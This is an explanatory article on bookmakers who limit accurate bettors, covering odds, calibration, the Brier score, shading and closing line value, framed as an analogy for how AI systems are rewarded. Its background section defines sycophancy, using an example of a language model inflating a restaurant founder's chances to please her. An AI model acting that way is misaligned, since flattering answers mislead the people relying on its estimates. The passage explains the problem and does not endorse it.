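# Why some bookmakers limit winning bettors, and what that implies for rewarding accurate AI

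## Odds, calibration and reward: the background

Bookmakers quote odds on uncertain events, mostly sporting ones, and pay customers who back the right result. They disagree about whether to keep taking bets from customers who are right too often. Gadoon Kyrollos, a professional bettor from New Jersey who stakes millions of dollars a year, has been turned away by one bookmaker and accepted by another. The state's first legal sportsbook opened in 2018 at the Monmouth Park racetrack, run by the British bookmaker William Hill. Kyrollos went there to bet, the journalist David Hill reported in The Ringer the following year. On the first day the sportsbook took $5,000 bets from him on baseball. On the second he asked to bet $50,000 on a World Cup match and was allowed $10,000. On the third a manager told him the company would take no more of his bets. When Kyrollos asked whether this was because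 he had won too much and bet too well, the manager said, "More than likely, yes." The Hard Rock casino in Atlantic City does take his bets. Its president, Joe Lupo, told the journalist that once a bookmaker posts a price, anyone should be able to bet at it.

In a statement to The Ringer, William Hill denied banning people simply for winning. It gave other reasons for its bans, including account sharing and using software to scrape its prices.

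People who use, test and sell AI systems face a choice similar to the bookmaker's. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can give an accurate answer that the recipient dislikes, such as a low estimate of a new company's chances. The recipient can rate the answer poorly or learn from it. Developers train models partly on such ratings, so a model that gets low ratings for accurate answers may become less accurate. Do users, testers and companies penalise accurate answers they dislike? And what sort of reward would keep an AI forecaster reporting its probabilities honestly?

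### Odds, handle and hold

Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet returns for each unit staked, including the stake. At odds of 2, a winning $10 bet returns $20, of which $10 is profit. Odds are fair when a bettor who repeated the same bet many times would expect to break even on average, which happens when the odds equal one divided by the probability of the outcome. An event with a 50% chance has fair odds of 2, and an event with a 25% chance has fair odds of 4. Dividing one by the odds gives the implied probability, which is the probability at which those odds would be fair.

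Bookmakers post odds somewhat below the fair value, and the difference is their charge for taking the bet. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, compare this to American roulette. A bet on red wins on 18 of the wheel's 38 numbers, so the fair odds are 38/18, or about 2.11. The casino pays odds of 2, so on average it keeps about 5.3 cents of every dollar bet.

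The standard price in American sports betting comes from the point spread, a handicap that the bookmaker sets so that each side has a roughly even chance. The Ringer credits the idea to Charles McNeil, a Chicago securities analyst who quit his job to bet on sports. Bookmakers realized how good he was and stopped taking his bets, so by the early 1940s he had become a bookmaker. He paid $10 on a winning $11 bet. Customers today typically bet at the same ratio, staking 110 to win 100, which American bookmakers write as −110. A winning bet returns 210, so the decimal odds are 210/110, or 1.909, and the implied probability is 110/210, or 52.4%.

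That figure is also the break-even win rate. For a bettor whose true chance of winning is *p*, the expected profit on each unit staked is

*p* × odds − 1,

and at odds of 1.909 this is zero when *p* is 52.4%. Someone who wins half of these bets loses about 4.5 cents per dollar. Someone who wins 53% gains 1.2 cents, and at 55% the gain is 5 cents. Kyrollos put his own expected return at between 1% and 2% of what he stakes, which at the standard price would mean winning roughly 53% of the time. With margins that thin, he has to stake a great deal to make a living.

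The formula implies that a good bettor needs a more accurate probability than the one in the price, but need not be good at picking winners. Newcomers to betting often miss this. An outsider with a 25% chance of winning is an excellent bet at odds of 5. It loses three times out of four, but the expected profit is 0.25 × 5 − 1, or 25 cents on the dollar.

Handle is the total amount customers stake. Hold is the share of the handle that a bookmaker keeps from its built-in margin when its liabilities are balanced, so that it would pay out the same sum whichever side won. Suppose one customer on each side of a game stakes 110. The handle is 220, and the bookmaker pays 210 to the winner and keeps 10. The hold is 10/220, or about 4.5%. The implied probabilities of the two sides add up to 104.8%, and the extra 4.8 points are called the vig. Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit—Bias Identity in Sports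 Betting*, notes that people also use "vig" for the hold and for the 10% surcharge on the stake.

In the 1960s, Nevada bookmakers paid a 10% tax on their handle, which is all the money bet with them, but a sportsbook could expect to hold, or keep, only about 4% of it, according to The Ringer. This kept Las Vegas casinos out of the business. They opened luxurious sportsbooks after the tax came down.

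Books seldom balance exactly. If customers stake 330 on one team and 110 on the other, the bookmaker loses 190 when the popular team wins and gains 230 when it loses. If both results are equally likely, the average gain is 20 on a handle of 440, which is 4.5% again. So a lopsided book makes any single game riskier but does not by itself change the bookmaker's long-run earnings. The average gain falls below the hold when the money tends to land on sides that win more often than their price implies, and those are the sides accurate bettors choose.

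### Soft and sharp bookmakers

A soft bookmaker serves casual bettors and largely follows prices that other firms set. It restricts customers who bet accurately, usually by lowering the maximum stake it accepts from them.

A sharp bookmaker accepts accurate bettors and uses their bets to correct its odds. It typically works on a thinner margin and relies on a large volume of bets.

Pinnacle, an online bookmaker based in Curaçao, is the standard example of a sharp one. William Hill is a soft bookmaker, if Kyrollos and the other professionals in Hill's article are right about the company.

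Writers on betting have several names for the division between soft and sharp bookmakers. In *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues sort European football bookmakers into "position-takers", which seldom change their odds and restrict informed customers, and "book-balancers", which change their odds often and restrict hardly anyone. These labels describe how a firm manages its risk, but in practice position-takers are soft bookmakers and book-balancers are sharp ones. In Bennett and Weber's *David Hill and Geoff Bennett discuss the business of sports betting* (2026), Hill says that some people call the large American firms that limit winners, such as FanDuel and DraftKings, "recreational sportsbooks". Bettors also call a customer who beats the bookmaker over the long run a "sharp" and a casual customer a "square".

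Some firms fall in between. Rufus Peabody, another professional bettor, told The Ringer that Nevada sportsbooks used to post a maximum stake on the wall and let accurate customers bet up to it, though they might take more from a high roller they knew well. The sportsbooks then moved their prices in response to the accurate customers' bets.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking calibration requires a long record of forecasts, because a single 70% event that fails to happen does not prove the forecaster made a mistake.

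Kaunitz and colleagues checked the calibration of bookmakers' odds using 479,440 football matches from 2005 to 2015, with final pre-match odds from up to 32 bookmakers per match. For each possible result (home win, draw or away win), they averaged the odds across bookmakers and converted the average into an implied probability. They then grouped the results by implied probability, in bins 1.25 percentage points wide, and measured how often the results in each bin happened. The observed frequencies lay almost on a straight line, slightly below the implied probabilities. By their regression, home wins with an implied probability of 50% happened about 47% of the time. The bookmaker's margin produces a gap of this sort, because odds below the fair value overstate the chance of every result. Apart from the margin, the average odds were close to calibrated.

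A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose the player listed first on the programme wins 50 of 100 tennis matches. One forecaster gives that player a 50% chance in every match. Another gives 80% in half of the matches and 20% in the rest, and the first-listed player wins 40 of the 50 matches at 80% and 10 of the 50 at 20%. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the one who always says 50% can't tell which matches the first-listed player is more likely to win. If a bookmaker offered the standard price on every player, that forecaster would never find a bet worth making, because 50% is below the 52.4% needed to break even. The other would find a good bet in every match.

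The Brier score picks up this difference. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its simplest form it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome,

(*f* − *y*)²,

where *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens, and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Low scores are good: zero is perfect, and 1 is the penalty for being certain and wrong.

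Over the 100 tennis matches, the forecaster who always says 50% averages a Brier score of 0.25, and the one who says 80% or 20% averages 0.16. If the second forecaster had exaggerated and said 100% or 0% instead, the average would have been 0.20, which is better than saying 50% throughout but worse than reporting the honest figures. The Brier score is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true probabilities.

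### How rewards shape a language model

A developer first trains a language model to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, then trains it further on scores, or rewards, for whole answers. Some of these scores are based on human judgement. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better. They could never read the millions of answers that training requires, so the developer uses their choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a number, *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), so equal numbers mean an even chance and a lead of one point means about 73%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit people's choices. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the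 language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks, an automatic check can supply the score instead. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, run code to see whether it works, or give a forecast a Brier score once the event is over. Developers commonly train one model on both kinds of reward.

A grader is anything that scores an AI system's output in training or testing. It can be a person, a reward model, an automatic check or a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. A user, who asks the system questions and reads its replies, also becomes a grader when a chatbot has a thumbs-up button and the developer trains on the clicks.

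A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use and can change, restrict or replace it. A bank that runs a customer-service chatbot is a deployer even if another firm built the model. A developer that offers its own model to the public is also a deployer.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Suppose the founder of a restaurant asks a model how likely the business is to last five years, and the model's best estimate is 30%. Answering 60% because she sounds hopeful would be sycophantic. It isn't sycophantic to say 30% kindly and add what might improve her chances, because the estimate is unchanged, or to praise a plan that deserves it. A harder case is a reply that gives no number and mentions only the evidence in the restaurant's favour. Every sentence may be true, but the reply is still sycophantic if the model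 chose that evidence to please her and it leaves her thinking her chances are well above 30%.

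## Why accurate bettors cost soft bookmakers money and help sharp ones

Bookmakers make money when customers back losing sides, and a short formula gives the amount. Suppose customers stake one unit in total on a game, and a share *Q* of it goes on the side that loses. Let *f* be the profit on a winning unit, which is 0.909 at the standard price. The bookmaker keeps *Q* and pays winnings of *f* × (1 − *Q*), so its profit is

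*Q* − *f*(1 − *Q*) = (1 + *f*)*Q* − *f*.

Dmochowski published this relationship in September 2026 and calls it the profit–bias identity. *Q* is the average share of the money bet on the losing side over many games. When *Q* is 50%, the bookmaker earns 4.5 cents per dollar bet, which is the hold. That profit rises or falls by 1.9 cents with each percentage point change in *Q*, and reaches zero when *Q* falls to 47.6%.

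A customer who wins 55% of equal-sized bets has put 45% of the money on losing sides. The bookmaker loses about 5 cents on every dollar that customer stakes (1.909 × 0.45 − 0.909 ≈ −0.05). If such customers staked a fifth of all the money and everyone else won half the time, the bookmaker's average profit would drop from 4.5 cents to 2.6 cents per dollar.

### Shading, lean and covariance

*Q* can stray from 50% for more than one reason, and Dmochowski's main contribution is to separate them. Shading is how far the bookmaker's price overstates a team's chance. Lean is how far that team's share of the money exceeds an even split. For a point-spread bet at the standard price,

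profit = hold + 2(1 + *f*) × (shading × lean + covariance).

Suppose a popular home team attracts 70% of the money at a price that implies a 50% chance of winning, but its true chance is 47%. The shading is 0.03 and the lean is 0.20. Multiplying these together and then by 3.82 gives an extra hold of 2.3 cents per dollar. The bookmaker needs both to earn this extra, because a lean adds nothing at a correct price, and if customers split their money evenly, the bookmaker gives back on the other team whatever it gains on the overpriced one.

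The covariance is positive when a team attracts more money in the games it loses than in the games it wins, and negative when the reverse is true. If a fairly priced home team gets 55% of the money in the games it wins and 45% in the games it loses, the covariance is −0.025. This lowers the hold by 9.5 cents per dollar bet, so the bookmaker loses 5 cents per dollar.

Accurate bettors can reduce the bookmaker's profit through either term. If the price is wrong and they back the underpriced team, shading and lean have opposite signs. If they know something about tonight's game that the price doesn't reflect, such as a player's injury, the covariance turns negative.

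### Pricing against the public

In *How Do Markets Function?* (2002), the economist Steven Levitt found that bookmakers do not set prices to attract equal money on both sides and profit from the margin, although many people believe they do. Economists usually cite the 2004 version in the *Economic Journal*. Levitt's data came from a contest at an online sportsbook during the 2001 National Football League season. The 285 entrants paid $250 each and made a total of 19,770 picks, choosing five games a week against the point spread.

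In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks were on one side, usually the favourite's. Favourites playing away drew 68% of the picks in their games, and those picks won only 47.8% of the time. Levitt concluded that bookmakers know which teams customers like and make bets on them slightly too expensive. He estimated that customers therefore win 49.45% of their bets, which raises the bookmaker's gross profit by 23%, from about 4.5% of the money bet to 5.6%. He put the bookmaker's chance of losing money over a season of about 250 games below 1%.

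Whelan and Hegarty (2026), in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*, also argue that bookmakers set odds to maximise profit rather than to earn the same amount whoever wins. Hegarty spent many years as a bookmaker.

Accurate bettors limit how far a bookmaker can shade its prices. Between 1980 and 2001, favourites playing away beat the spread only 46.7% of the time, so someone who always bet against them would have won 53.3% of bets, just above the break-even rate of 52.4%. Any more shading would have made that simple strategy really profitable. Levitt's model assumes every customer gets the same price. A bookmaker that can turn away customers who notice the shading can shade further, so an accurate bettor may cost it more than the money he wins.

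Levitt found little evidence that any of the contestants could beat the spread consistently, and their past results did not predict their later ones. But a full season of 85 picks is a weak test of skill. Someone with a 55% chance of winning each pick would average about 47 wins, compared with 42 or 43 for someone tossing a coin, and luck alone typically moves the total by four or five.

Dmochowski looked for shading at DraftKings, using the share of money on each side of run-line bets (a handicap fixed at 1.5 runs) on 1,139 Major League Baseball games played between late May and late August 2026. Customers heavily backed favourites, whose share of the money exceeded the chance implied by their price by 24 to 30 percentage points. With an imbalance that large, each point of shading would have earned the bookmaker another 1.35 cents per dollar bet. But Dmochowski detected no shading. The average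 profit was 5.2% of the money bet, statistically indistinguishable from the hold of 4.4%.

Across all the games, the covariance was positive. The home team's share of the money was 5.8 points higher in games it lost than in games it won. This gap vanished when Dmochowski separated the games by which team was the favourite. Home favourites attracted more money and, in this sample, beat the handicap slightly less often than their price implied, so pooling all the games made the money and the result look linked.

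The baseball results don't refute Levitt. The 95% confidence interval for the profit ran from 0.9% to 9.4%, and a 23% boost to the hold would have given 5.4%, close to what Dmochowski observed. The data do make shading of more than 3.7 points towards the popular side unlikely. They can't show how much accurate bettors would cost DraftKings if it took all their bets, because the company limits winners and the sample therefore leaves out much of the money they would have bet.

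### What happens when insiders bet

The economist Hyun Song Shin published a model in 1991 in which insiders who know the result place some of the bets. The bookmaker can't tell who they are, so it protects itself by offering everyone worse odds. Economists often cite Shin's work to explain why bets on outsiders lose more, on average, than bets on favourites.

In 84,230 European football matches, the tenth of bets least likely to win lost 17 cents on the dollar, while the tenth most likely to win lost 2. Karl Whelan argues in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* (2023), and again in the 2025 journal version, that insiders explain very little of this difference. Shin's model assumes that ordinary bettors' beliefs are unrelated to the true probabilities, which means they would accept terrible odds. As a result, the implied probabilities of the two sides add up to between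 130% and 150% in the model, compared with an average of about 107% in real football odds.

Whelan replaced these bettors with people whose estimates fall within six percentage points of the truth and are right on average. With this change, insiders barely affect the odds on favourites relative to outsiders. When the favourite has a 60% chance, raising the insiders' share of the money from zero to 10% moves the ratio of the favourite's odds to the outsider's from 0.682 to 0.685. The pattern comes from disagreement among ordinary bettors, because those who back outsiders are less sensitive to the price. Insiders do produce the pattern in another model, which Shin published in 1992, but its ordinary bettors ignore the odds almost entirely, and Whelan thinks real bettors plainly don't. Off-site betting doubled within a year when Britain abolished a tax on bettors in 2001 and taxed bookmakers'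 profits instead, which suggests that bettors do respond to price.

Insiders have a much more drastic effect in Whelan's version, where they shut the market down. If they bet 2.5% of the money, the bookmaker can profit only on games where the favourite's chance of winning is above 67%. At 5%, that chance must be above 85%, and with many more insiders than that, no game is worth offering, because the odds that would cover the bookmaker's losses to insiders are too poor for anyone else to accept. Whelan's insiders are never wrong, but a larger group with patchier knowledge has the same effect. For example, insiders with 2.5% of the money have the same effect as bettors with 25% who know the result one time in ten and otherwise bet like everybody else.

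The market collapses if a bookmaker's only defence against accurate bettors is to offer everyone worse odds. Soft bookmakers can also limit how much accurate customers can bet, which lets them keep the odds good enough for the rest.

### What a sharp bet is worth

A bookmaker that accepts accurate bettors loses money on their bets but gets information in return, which can be a good trade. In an invented example, a bookmaker with a 2% hold offers odds of 1.96 on both teams in a game, as if each had a 50% chance, but Team A's true chance is 54%. A sharp customer sees this and bets 1,000 on Team A. The customer's expected profit is 1,000 × (0.54 × 1.96 − 1), or about 58, which is also the bookmaker's expected loss.

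Other customers then bet 50,000, 60% of it on Team A. At the old odds, the bookmaker expects to pay out 31,752 on Team A and 18,032 on Team B, for a profit of 216. If it has instead learned from the sharp bet and moved to the correct price, with odds of about 1.81 on Team A and 2.13 on Team B, it expects to pay out 98 cents per dollar bet on either team and keep 1,000. The sharp bet cost the bookmaker 58 and raised its expected profit on the later bets by 784. At that rate, the sharp bet pays for itself once other customers have bet about 3,700.

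The gain depends on where the later money goes:

| Share of the 50,000 on Team A | Expected profit at the old price | Expected profit at the corrected price |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 216 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 40% | 1,784 | 1,000 |

If only 40% of the money is on Team A, most customers are backing the other team, which the old price makes too expensive, so the bookmaker makes more money by leaving the mistake alone, as in Levitt's shading. A sharp bookmaker can't do this for long, because accurate customers would keep backing Team A at 1.96, costing it 58 on every 1,000 they bet. A soft bookmaker can keep the profitable mistake by restricting those customers.

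*Online Learning in Betting Markets* (Zhu, Soen and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version of this conflict between accuracy and profit. In its model, a bookmaker that charges no margin can expect a profit only if its price lies between its own estimate and its customers' average belief. A price equal to the average belief would reveal what customers collectively think but earn the bookmaker nothing.

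A margin lets a bookmaker make money even when its price is accurate, but it also deters some customers whose bets would give the bookmaker information. At the standard odds of 1.909, a bettor must win 52.4% of the time to break even, so a customer who knows that a team has a 52% chance has no reason to bet on it. At 1.96 the break-even rate is 51%, so that customer bets and the bookmaker can learn from the bet. This gives sharp bookmakers another reason to keep their margins low, besides attracting volume.

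### Copying the corrected price

Bookmakers publish their odds, so other bookmakers can copy them. In the example, a soft bookmaker can wait until a sharp firm cuts its odds on Team A from 1.96 to 1.81 and then make the same change, gaining the 784 without paying the 58.

Establish The Run, an American site that sells projections to bettors, says the large recreational sportsbooks "move on air", meaning that they change a price without taking a bet that would justify it. It says these firms will copy the prices of Circa, a sharp bookmaker in Las Vegas, whether or not they accept bets from winners, so accepting those bets would only add a cost.

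Dmochowski's hourly records from DraftKings fit this description. After a team's price rose, its share of the money fell slightly over the next few hours, but the price did not respond to changes in that share in the following 12 hours. The records don't identify the bettors, however, so a firm that ignored the crowd but reacted to a few respected customers might look the same. There is also older evidence from illegal bookmakers in the United States. Koleman Strumpf's *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* found that their prices closely followed those of the legal market, and that the larger operations charged customers different prices depending on how they bet.

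A bookmaker can copy a price only where somebody else has a good one. Establish The Run compared the bets two bookmakers offered the day before a round of basketball games. DraftKings let customers bet on how many steals a reserve player for the New Orleans Pelicans would make, while Circa offered only the spread, the winner and the total score. A soft bookmaker may find no sharp price to copy for a reserve's steals, and an attentive fan could easily know more than it does. It can offer the bet anyway because it can get rid of customers who turn out to be good at it. Establish The Run argues that a firm obliged to take large bets from everyone would drop such markets. Dorson (2025) reported in *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* that the consultant Dustin Gouker similarly warned the Massachusetts Gaming Commission that he expected operators that could no longer limit customers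 to offer fewer markets, worse odds and fewer promotions.

Establish The Run argues that many bettors who complain about limits win by spotting prices at soft bookmakers that lag behind those at sharp ones. If every bookmaker welcomed winners and corrected its own prices, those opportunities would disappear and most winning bettors would stop winning.

### How Pinnacle and Circa use winning bettors

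Circa opened its first sportsbooks in 2019. Its director, Matt Metcalf, had been a professional bettor for eight years, and he explained how Circa handles sharp bettors in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Circa sportsbook welcomes sharp bettors* the following year. Early in the week, the maximum bet on a football game is often in the low thousands of dollars. When sharp customers bet, Circa moves the price, and it keeps moving it until they lose interest. It raises the maximum as the game approaches. By Sunday, Metcalf said, Circa has seen nearly all the sharp bets it will get and is comfortable accepting a bet of $100,000 or $200,000 from a single customer.

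Low early limits reduce what the bookmaker pays for the information. A $2,000 bet on the mispriced team in the example above would cost the bookmaker about $117 on average. Circa needed that protection because it was the first bookmaker in the world to post prices on each week's college football games, and some of those prices were badly wrong. One Sunday it made Purdue a two-point favourite over Iowa, but by Monday Iowa was the favourite by four. Circa listed 13 games whose prices had moved at least three points since opening.

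Pinnacle advertises a policy of "Winners Welcome". Complete Sports, in an article that reads like promotion for the company, says Pinnacle takes six-figure bets on major events and uses sharp customers to find errors in its odds. The article also says it is a misconception that these customers beat Pinnacle in the long run. That is hard to believe as a general claim, since a bet that exposes a serious mistake in the price has a positive expected profit. It could be true of some customers. Someone who wins 50.7% of bets at odds of 1.96 is slightly more accurate than the price but still loses money because of the margin, so the bookmaker makes a small profit while learning a little about its odds.

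Customers can bluff a bookmaker that learns from their bets. *Dynamic Learning and Market Making in Spread Betting Markets with Informed Bettors* (Birge, Feng and colleagues, 2018) models a bookmaker that can't tell its customers apart, one of whom is informed. If the bookmaker updates its prices by a standard statistical method that ignores the informed bettor, he can back the wrong team to push the price further from the truth, then bet the other way at better odds. His profit can grow in proportion to the number of bets. The researchers propose moving prices more slowly, in response to the difference between the number of bets on the two sides. Bluffing then stops being worthwhile, and the price still reaches the right level, though it takes longer.

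Circa's low early limits could let a customer bluff by betting $2,000 the wrong way on Monday to move the odds, then far more the right way on Sunday. The main protection is presumably the other sharp customers, who would bet on the mispriced side before Sunday.

Neither firm takes unlimited bets. Circa's maximum depends on the event and the day. Edward Golden, founder of the betting advice service Right Angle Sports, told the Review-Journal that Circa announces in advance how much it will take and always takes it. He also said that some other Las Vegas sportsbooks accept larger bets at certain times of the week. It is harder to establish whether sharp bookmakers ever limit individual customers, but the European ones that Grant and colleagues studied restrict very few.

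Few bookmakers welcome accurate bettors, mainly because they can get most of the benefit for free by copying the odds of bookmakers that do. Taking bets from winners also requires skill. Complete Sports reports that Marco Blume, Pinnacle's trading director, described the job as having to "survive in a shark tank". Winners would immediately hear about a new bookmaker that welcomed them, but the information in their bets is worth paying for only if enough casual money comes in later, and casual customers choose bookmakers for other reasons, such as promotions and a wide range of bets. Establish The Run suggests that a struggling firm could stand out by guaranteeing everyone a maximum bet of at least $100 on every market, but takes the fact that none has done so as a sign that it wouldn't be profitable.

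### Exchanges and prediction markets

A betting exchange takes no side in its customers' bets. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2025) describes how Betfair, the largest exchange, matches them with each other. Suppose Jim wants to bet £1 on Italy to beat Germany at odds of 4.3. Betfair matches him with Alice, who has offered to bet against Italy at those odds, and takes £3.30 from her. It holds their combined £4.30 and pays it to Jim if Italy win and to Alice if they don't. Betfair earns a commission on the winner's profit, typically 2% in recent years. That comes to 6.6 pence if Jim wins and 2 pence if Alice does.

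Betfair's earnings therefore don't depend on the share of money on the losing side. It earns something on every match however accurate its customers are, and a professional who bets constantly is one of its best sources of commission. Accurate bettors win their money from other customers, and Whelan's data on more than 200,000 football matches show roughly which customers lose it. In bets made before or early in a match, people who accepted the odds on offer tended to lose, especially on outsiders, while people who posted offers and waited came close to breaking even.

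An exchange does have an indirect interest in who wins. If accurate customers win so much that others leave, the exchange loses commission. Betfair has in the past charged its most consistently successful customers well above the standard rate. But customers who pay more can keep betting, so the price still reflects their information.

Prediction markets such as Kalshi work on the same principle. Customers buy a "yes" or "no" contract on an event, which pays a fixed sum if they are right and nothing otherwise. California sued Kalshi in late 2026, alleging that it offers illegal sports betting. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief* states that Kalshi earns revenue directly from fees on customers' wagers. Gouker told the Massachusetts regulator in 2025 that admitting prediction markets, exchanges and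 sharp bookmakers would be the best answer to complaints about limits, and that a prediction market was one place where people could bet without limits.

The marketplace is not always fully separate from the bettors. An exchange needs someone to offer a price when a customer arrives, and firms called market makers do this for a living unless the operator subsidises an automated one. Market makers take positions, so they lose money to accurate customers just as a bookmaker does. Kalshi has its own trading affiliate, Kalshi Trading, which critics have likened to a casino's house. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*, reports that the company also aggressively pursues outside market makers, including hedge funds and quantitative trading firms. In October 2026 Utah's attorney general sued five Kalshi companies and two firms from the trading group Susquehanna.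 The suit portrays the market makers as the house, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Utah Sues Kalshi and Susquehanna Over Prediction Market Bets*.

An operator whose affiliate bets against its customers has a reason to care which of them are accurate. An outside market maker has the same reason but less power to act on it, because on an open exchange it can offer worse prices but usually can't choose who accepts them.

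## How soft bookmakers detect and restrict accurate bettors

A soft bookmaker can choose whose bets it takes, but it first has to work out which customers are accurate, and their winnings are a poor guide. A bettor who bets at even money on outcomes with a 51.5% chance expects to make 3 cents on the dollar, but after 100 equal bets he would still be behind about 35% of the time.

### Closing line value

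Each of his bets wins or loses a whole unit, so the result of a single bet has a standard deviation of about 1. The average over *n* bets has a standard error (the typical error due to luck) of 1/√*n*. Statisticians often begin to discount luck when an average is two standard errors from zero. For an average profit of 3%, that takes

*n* = (2 × 1 / 0.03)² ≈ 4,400 bets.

At ten bets a week, he would need more than eight years to give the bookmaker good evidence of skill from his results. If he staked $500 on each bet, he could expect to be about $67,000 ahead by then.

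Bookmakers compare the odds a bettor takes with the closing line, which is the final price before the event begins, when bettors and bookmakers have had the most time to correct it. Closing line value is how much better his odds were than those final odds. If he bets at odds of 2 in the morning and the odds are 1.94 at kick-off, his closing line value is 2/1.94 − 1, or about 3%. Leaving aside the bookmaker's margin, odds of 1.94 are fair for a 51.5% chance. So if the final price is right, his closing line value equals his expected profit as a share of his stake, and the bookmaker can calculate it before the match is played.

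Closing line value also varies much less than results do, because prices usually move by a few per cent while a bet wins or loses everything. Suppose its standard deviation is 5% per bet. An average of 3% then stands two standard errors above zero after

*n* = (2 × 0.05 / 0.03)² ≈ 11 bets.

The noise is a twentieth as large, so the bookmaker needs only one four-hundredth as many bets.

A bookmaker that acted after 11 bets would miss half of the bettors with a 3% edge. It would also wrongly flag about 2.3% of customers with no skill, or 23,000 in every million, because they passed the threshold by luck. Waiting for three standard errors takes 25 bets and reduces the number wrongly flagged to about 1,350 per million.

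Rex Beyers, a bookmaker who has worked in Costa Rica and for Caesars, told Edelstein for *Cats, Mice, Handicappers, Touts, And Sportsbooks* (2025) that bookmakers initially learn less from whether a customer wins than from whether the customer is "beating the number". Beyers said bookmakers also look for accounts that bet on the same things at the same moment. Around 2010, his colleagues in Costa Rica subscribed to services that sell betting tips to see each tip as it went out. He assumes the largest American sportsbooks do the same now.

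Some customers bet on a good tipster's picks and also on their own bad ones. Beyers would put a note on such an account telling staff to move the price when the customer backed the tipster's picks, but not to move it much when the customer backed their own.

Tipsters have adapted. Edward Golden of Right Angle Sports, for example, first texts subscribers a bet to prepare, which may be a decoy. If he then tells them to place it, they have one to ten seconds before the price changes.

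### When closing line value misleads

Closing odds include the bookmaker's margin, so a bettor can beat them and still lose money. If both teams in an even game close at 1.909, someone who took 1.95 has a closing line value of 2.1% but an expected loss of 2.5%. Restricting this customer would reduce the bookmaker's expected profit.

The closing line's accuracy also depends on the betting behind it. If nobody accurate bets on how many steals a reserve basketball player will make, the last price may be no better than the first. A fan who knows the team's plans could then win steadily without beating the closing line. Conversely, if a bookmaker cuts its odds whenever a respected customer bets, he will seem to have beaten the closing line even when he was wrong, because his own bet moved it.

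A high closing line value does not prove that a bettor is good at forecasting. A customer who notices that one bookmaker is slow to follow price changes elsewhere can beat its closing line without having any opinion about the match. The bookmaker loses money to him just as it would to a good forecaster, so it has little reason to tell them apart. The difference is relevant, however, to whether bookmakers penalise accuracy as such.

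### Betting against the bookmakers' own average

Kaunitz and colleagues showed how little forecasting a winning strategy might need. Having found that the average odds across bookmakers were close to calibrated, they looked for single bookmakers whose odds were much higher than the average. They bet when the best odds available exceeded

1/(*p* − 0.05),

where *p* is the probability implied by the average odds. If the average odds on a home win are 2, *p* is 50%, and they would bet at any odds above 1/0.45, or 2.22. Home wins at that average price happened about 47% of the time, so the expected profit was at least 4 cents on the dollar.

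"Beating the Bookies with Their Own Numbers" first simulated its strategy on ten years of closing odds, making 56,435 bets with a return of 3.5%. Each bet was at the bookmaker's own closing price, so its closing line value at that bookmaker was zero. A bookmaker has to compare bets with other firms' closing odds as well as its own to spot a customer using this strategy.

A second simulation, using odds from one to five hours before each match, returned 9.9% on 6,994 bets. The researchers then spent several weeks making imaginary bets after checking that each price was still available. About 30% of the prices on their dashboard had already changed by the time they checked, but the 407 bets they could have made would have returned 5.5%.

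From April to September 2016, an operator placed 265 real bets of $50 each and made $957.50. The paper gives the return as 8.5%, but $957.50 on $13,250 of bets is 7.2%. A return of 8.5% would be right if the average stake had been about $42.50, which is conceivable because bookmakers reduced some of the bets. However, the paper describes the stakes as fixed at $50, and its 6.2% return for the imaginary and real bets combined also assumes $50 a bet.

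These live results are weak evidence that the strategy makes money. For the imaginary and real bets combined, the p-value was 0.089, meaning that random bets at the best available odds would have done at least as well about one time in 11. The real bets alone are even weaker evidence, because at the strategy's typical odds of around 2.3, luck moves the average return on 265 bets by about 7 percentage points, roughly the size of the entire profit. The ten-year simulation is much stronger statistical evidence, but it assumes that a customer could have bet at every price it used.

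Within a few months, Sportingbet had limited one bet to $1.25, Betway another to $10.45 and Interwetten a third to $11.11. Some firms insisted on inspecting bets by hand before accepting them, and the researchers gave up. Each bookmaker had seen only some of the 265 bets, so none of them could have inferred much from the results. They were presumably reacting to the prices the researchers chose. Kaunitz and colleagues called on governments to stop bookmakers from discriminating against successful customers, or at least to make them admit publicly that they do it.

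### Stake factors in Massachusetts

A stake factor is the number a bookmaker multiplies its default maximum bet by to set one customer's limit. If the default is $1,000, a customer with a stake factor of 0.05 can bet up to $50, and one with a factor of 2 can bet up to $2,000.

In December 2024, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked the state's licensed sportsbooks for the stake factor and closing line value of every customer whose stake factor was above or below 1. It also asked whether each customer had a VIP host, an employee who looks after valued customers. Carrie Torrisi, who heads the commission's sports wagering division, reported the results in a memo published with the commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) for September 30. Customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have lowered limits, and those who didn't were more likely to have raised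 ones. Very few customers with lowered limits had VIP status, which was far more common among those with raised limits.

On average, the sportsbooks had limited 0.64% of accounts. Of these, 57.6% had a maximum stake between 1% and 24% of the default, and another 12.7% had one below 1%. So about 70% of the limited accounts had a maximum stake of less than a quarter of the default.

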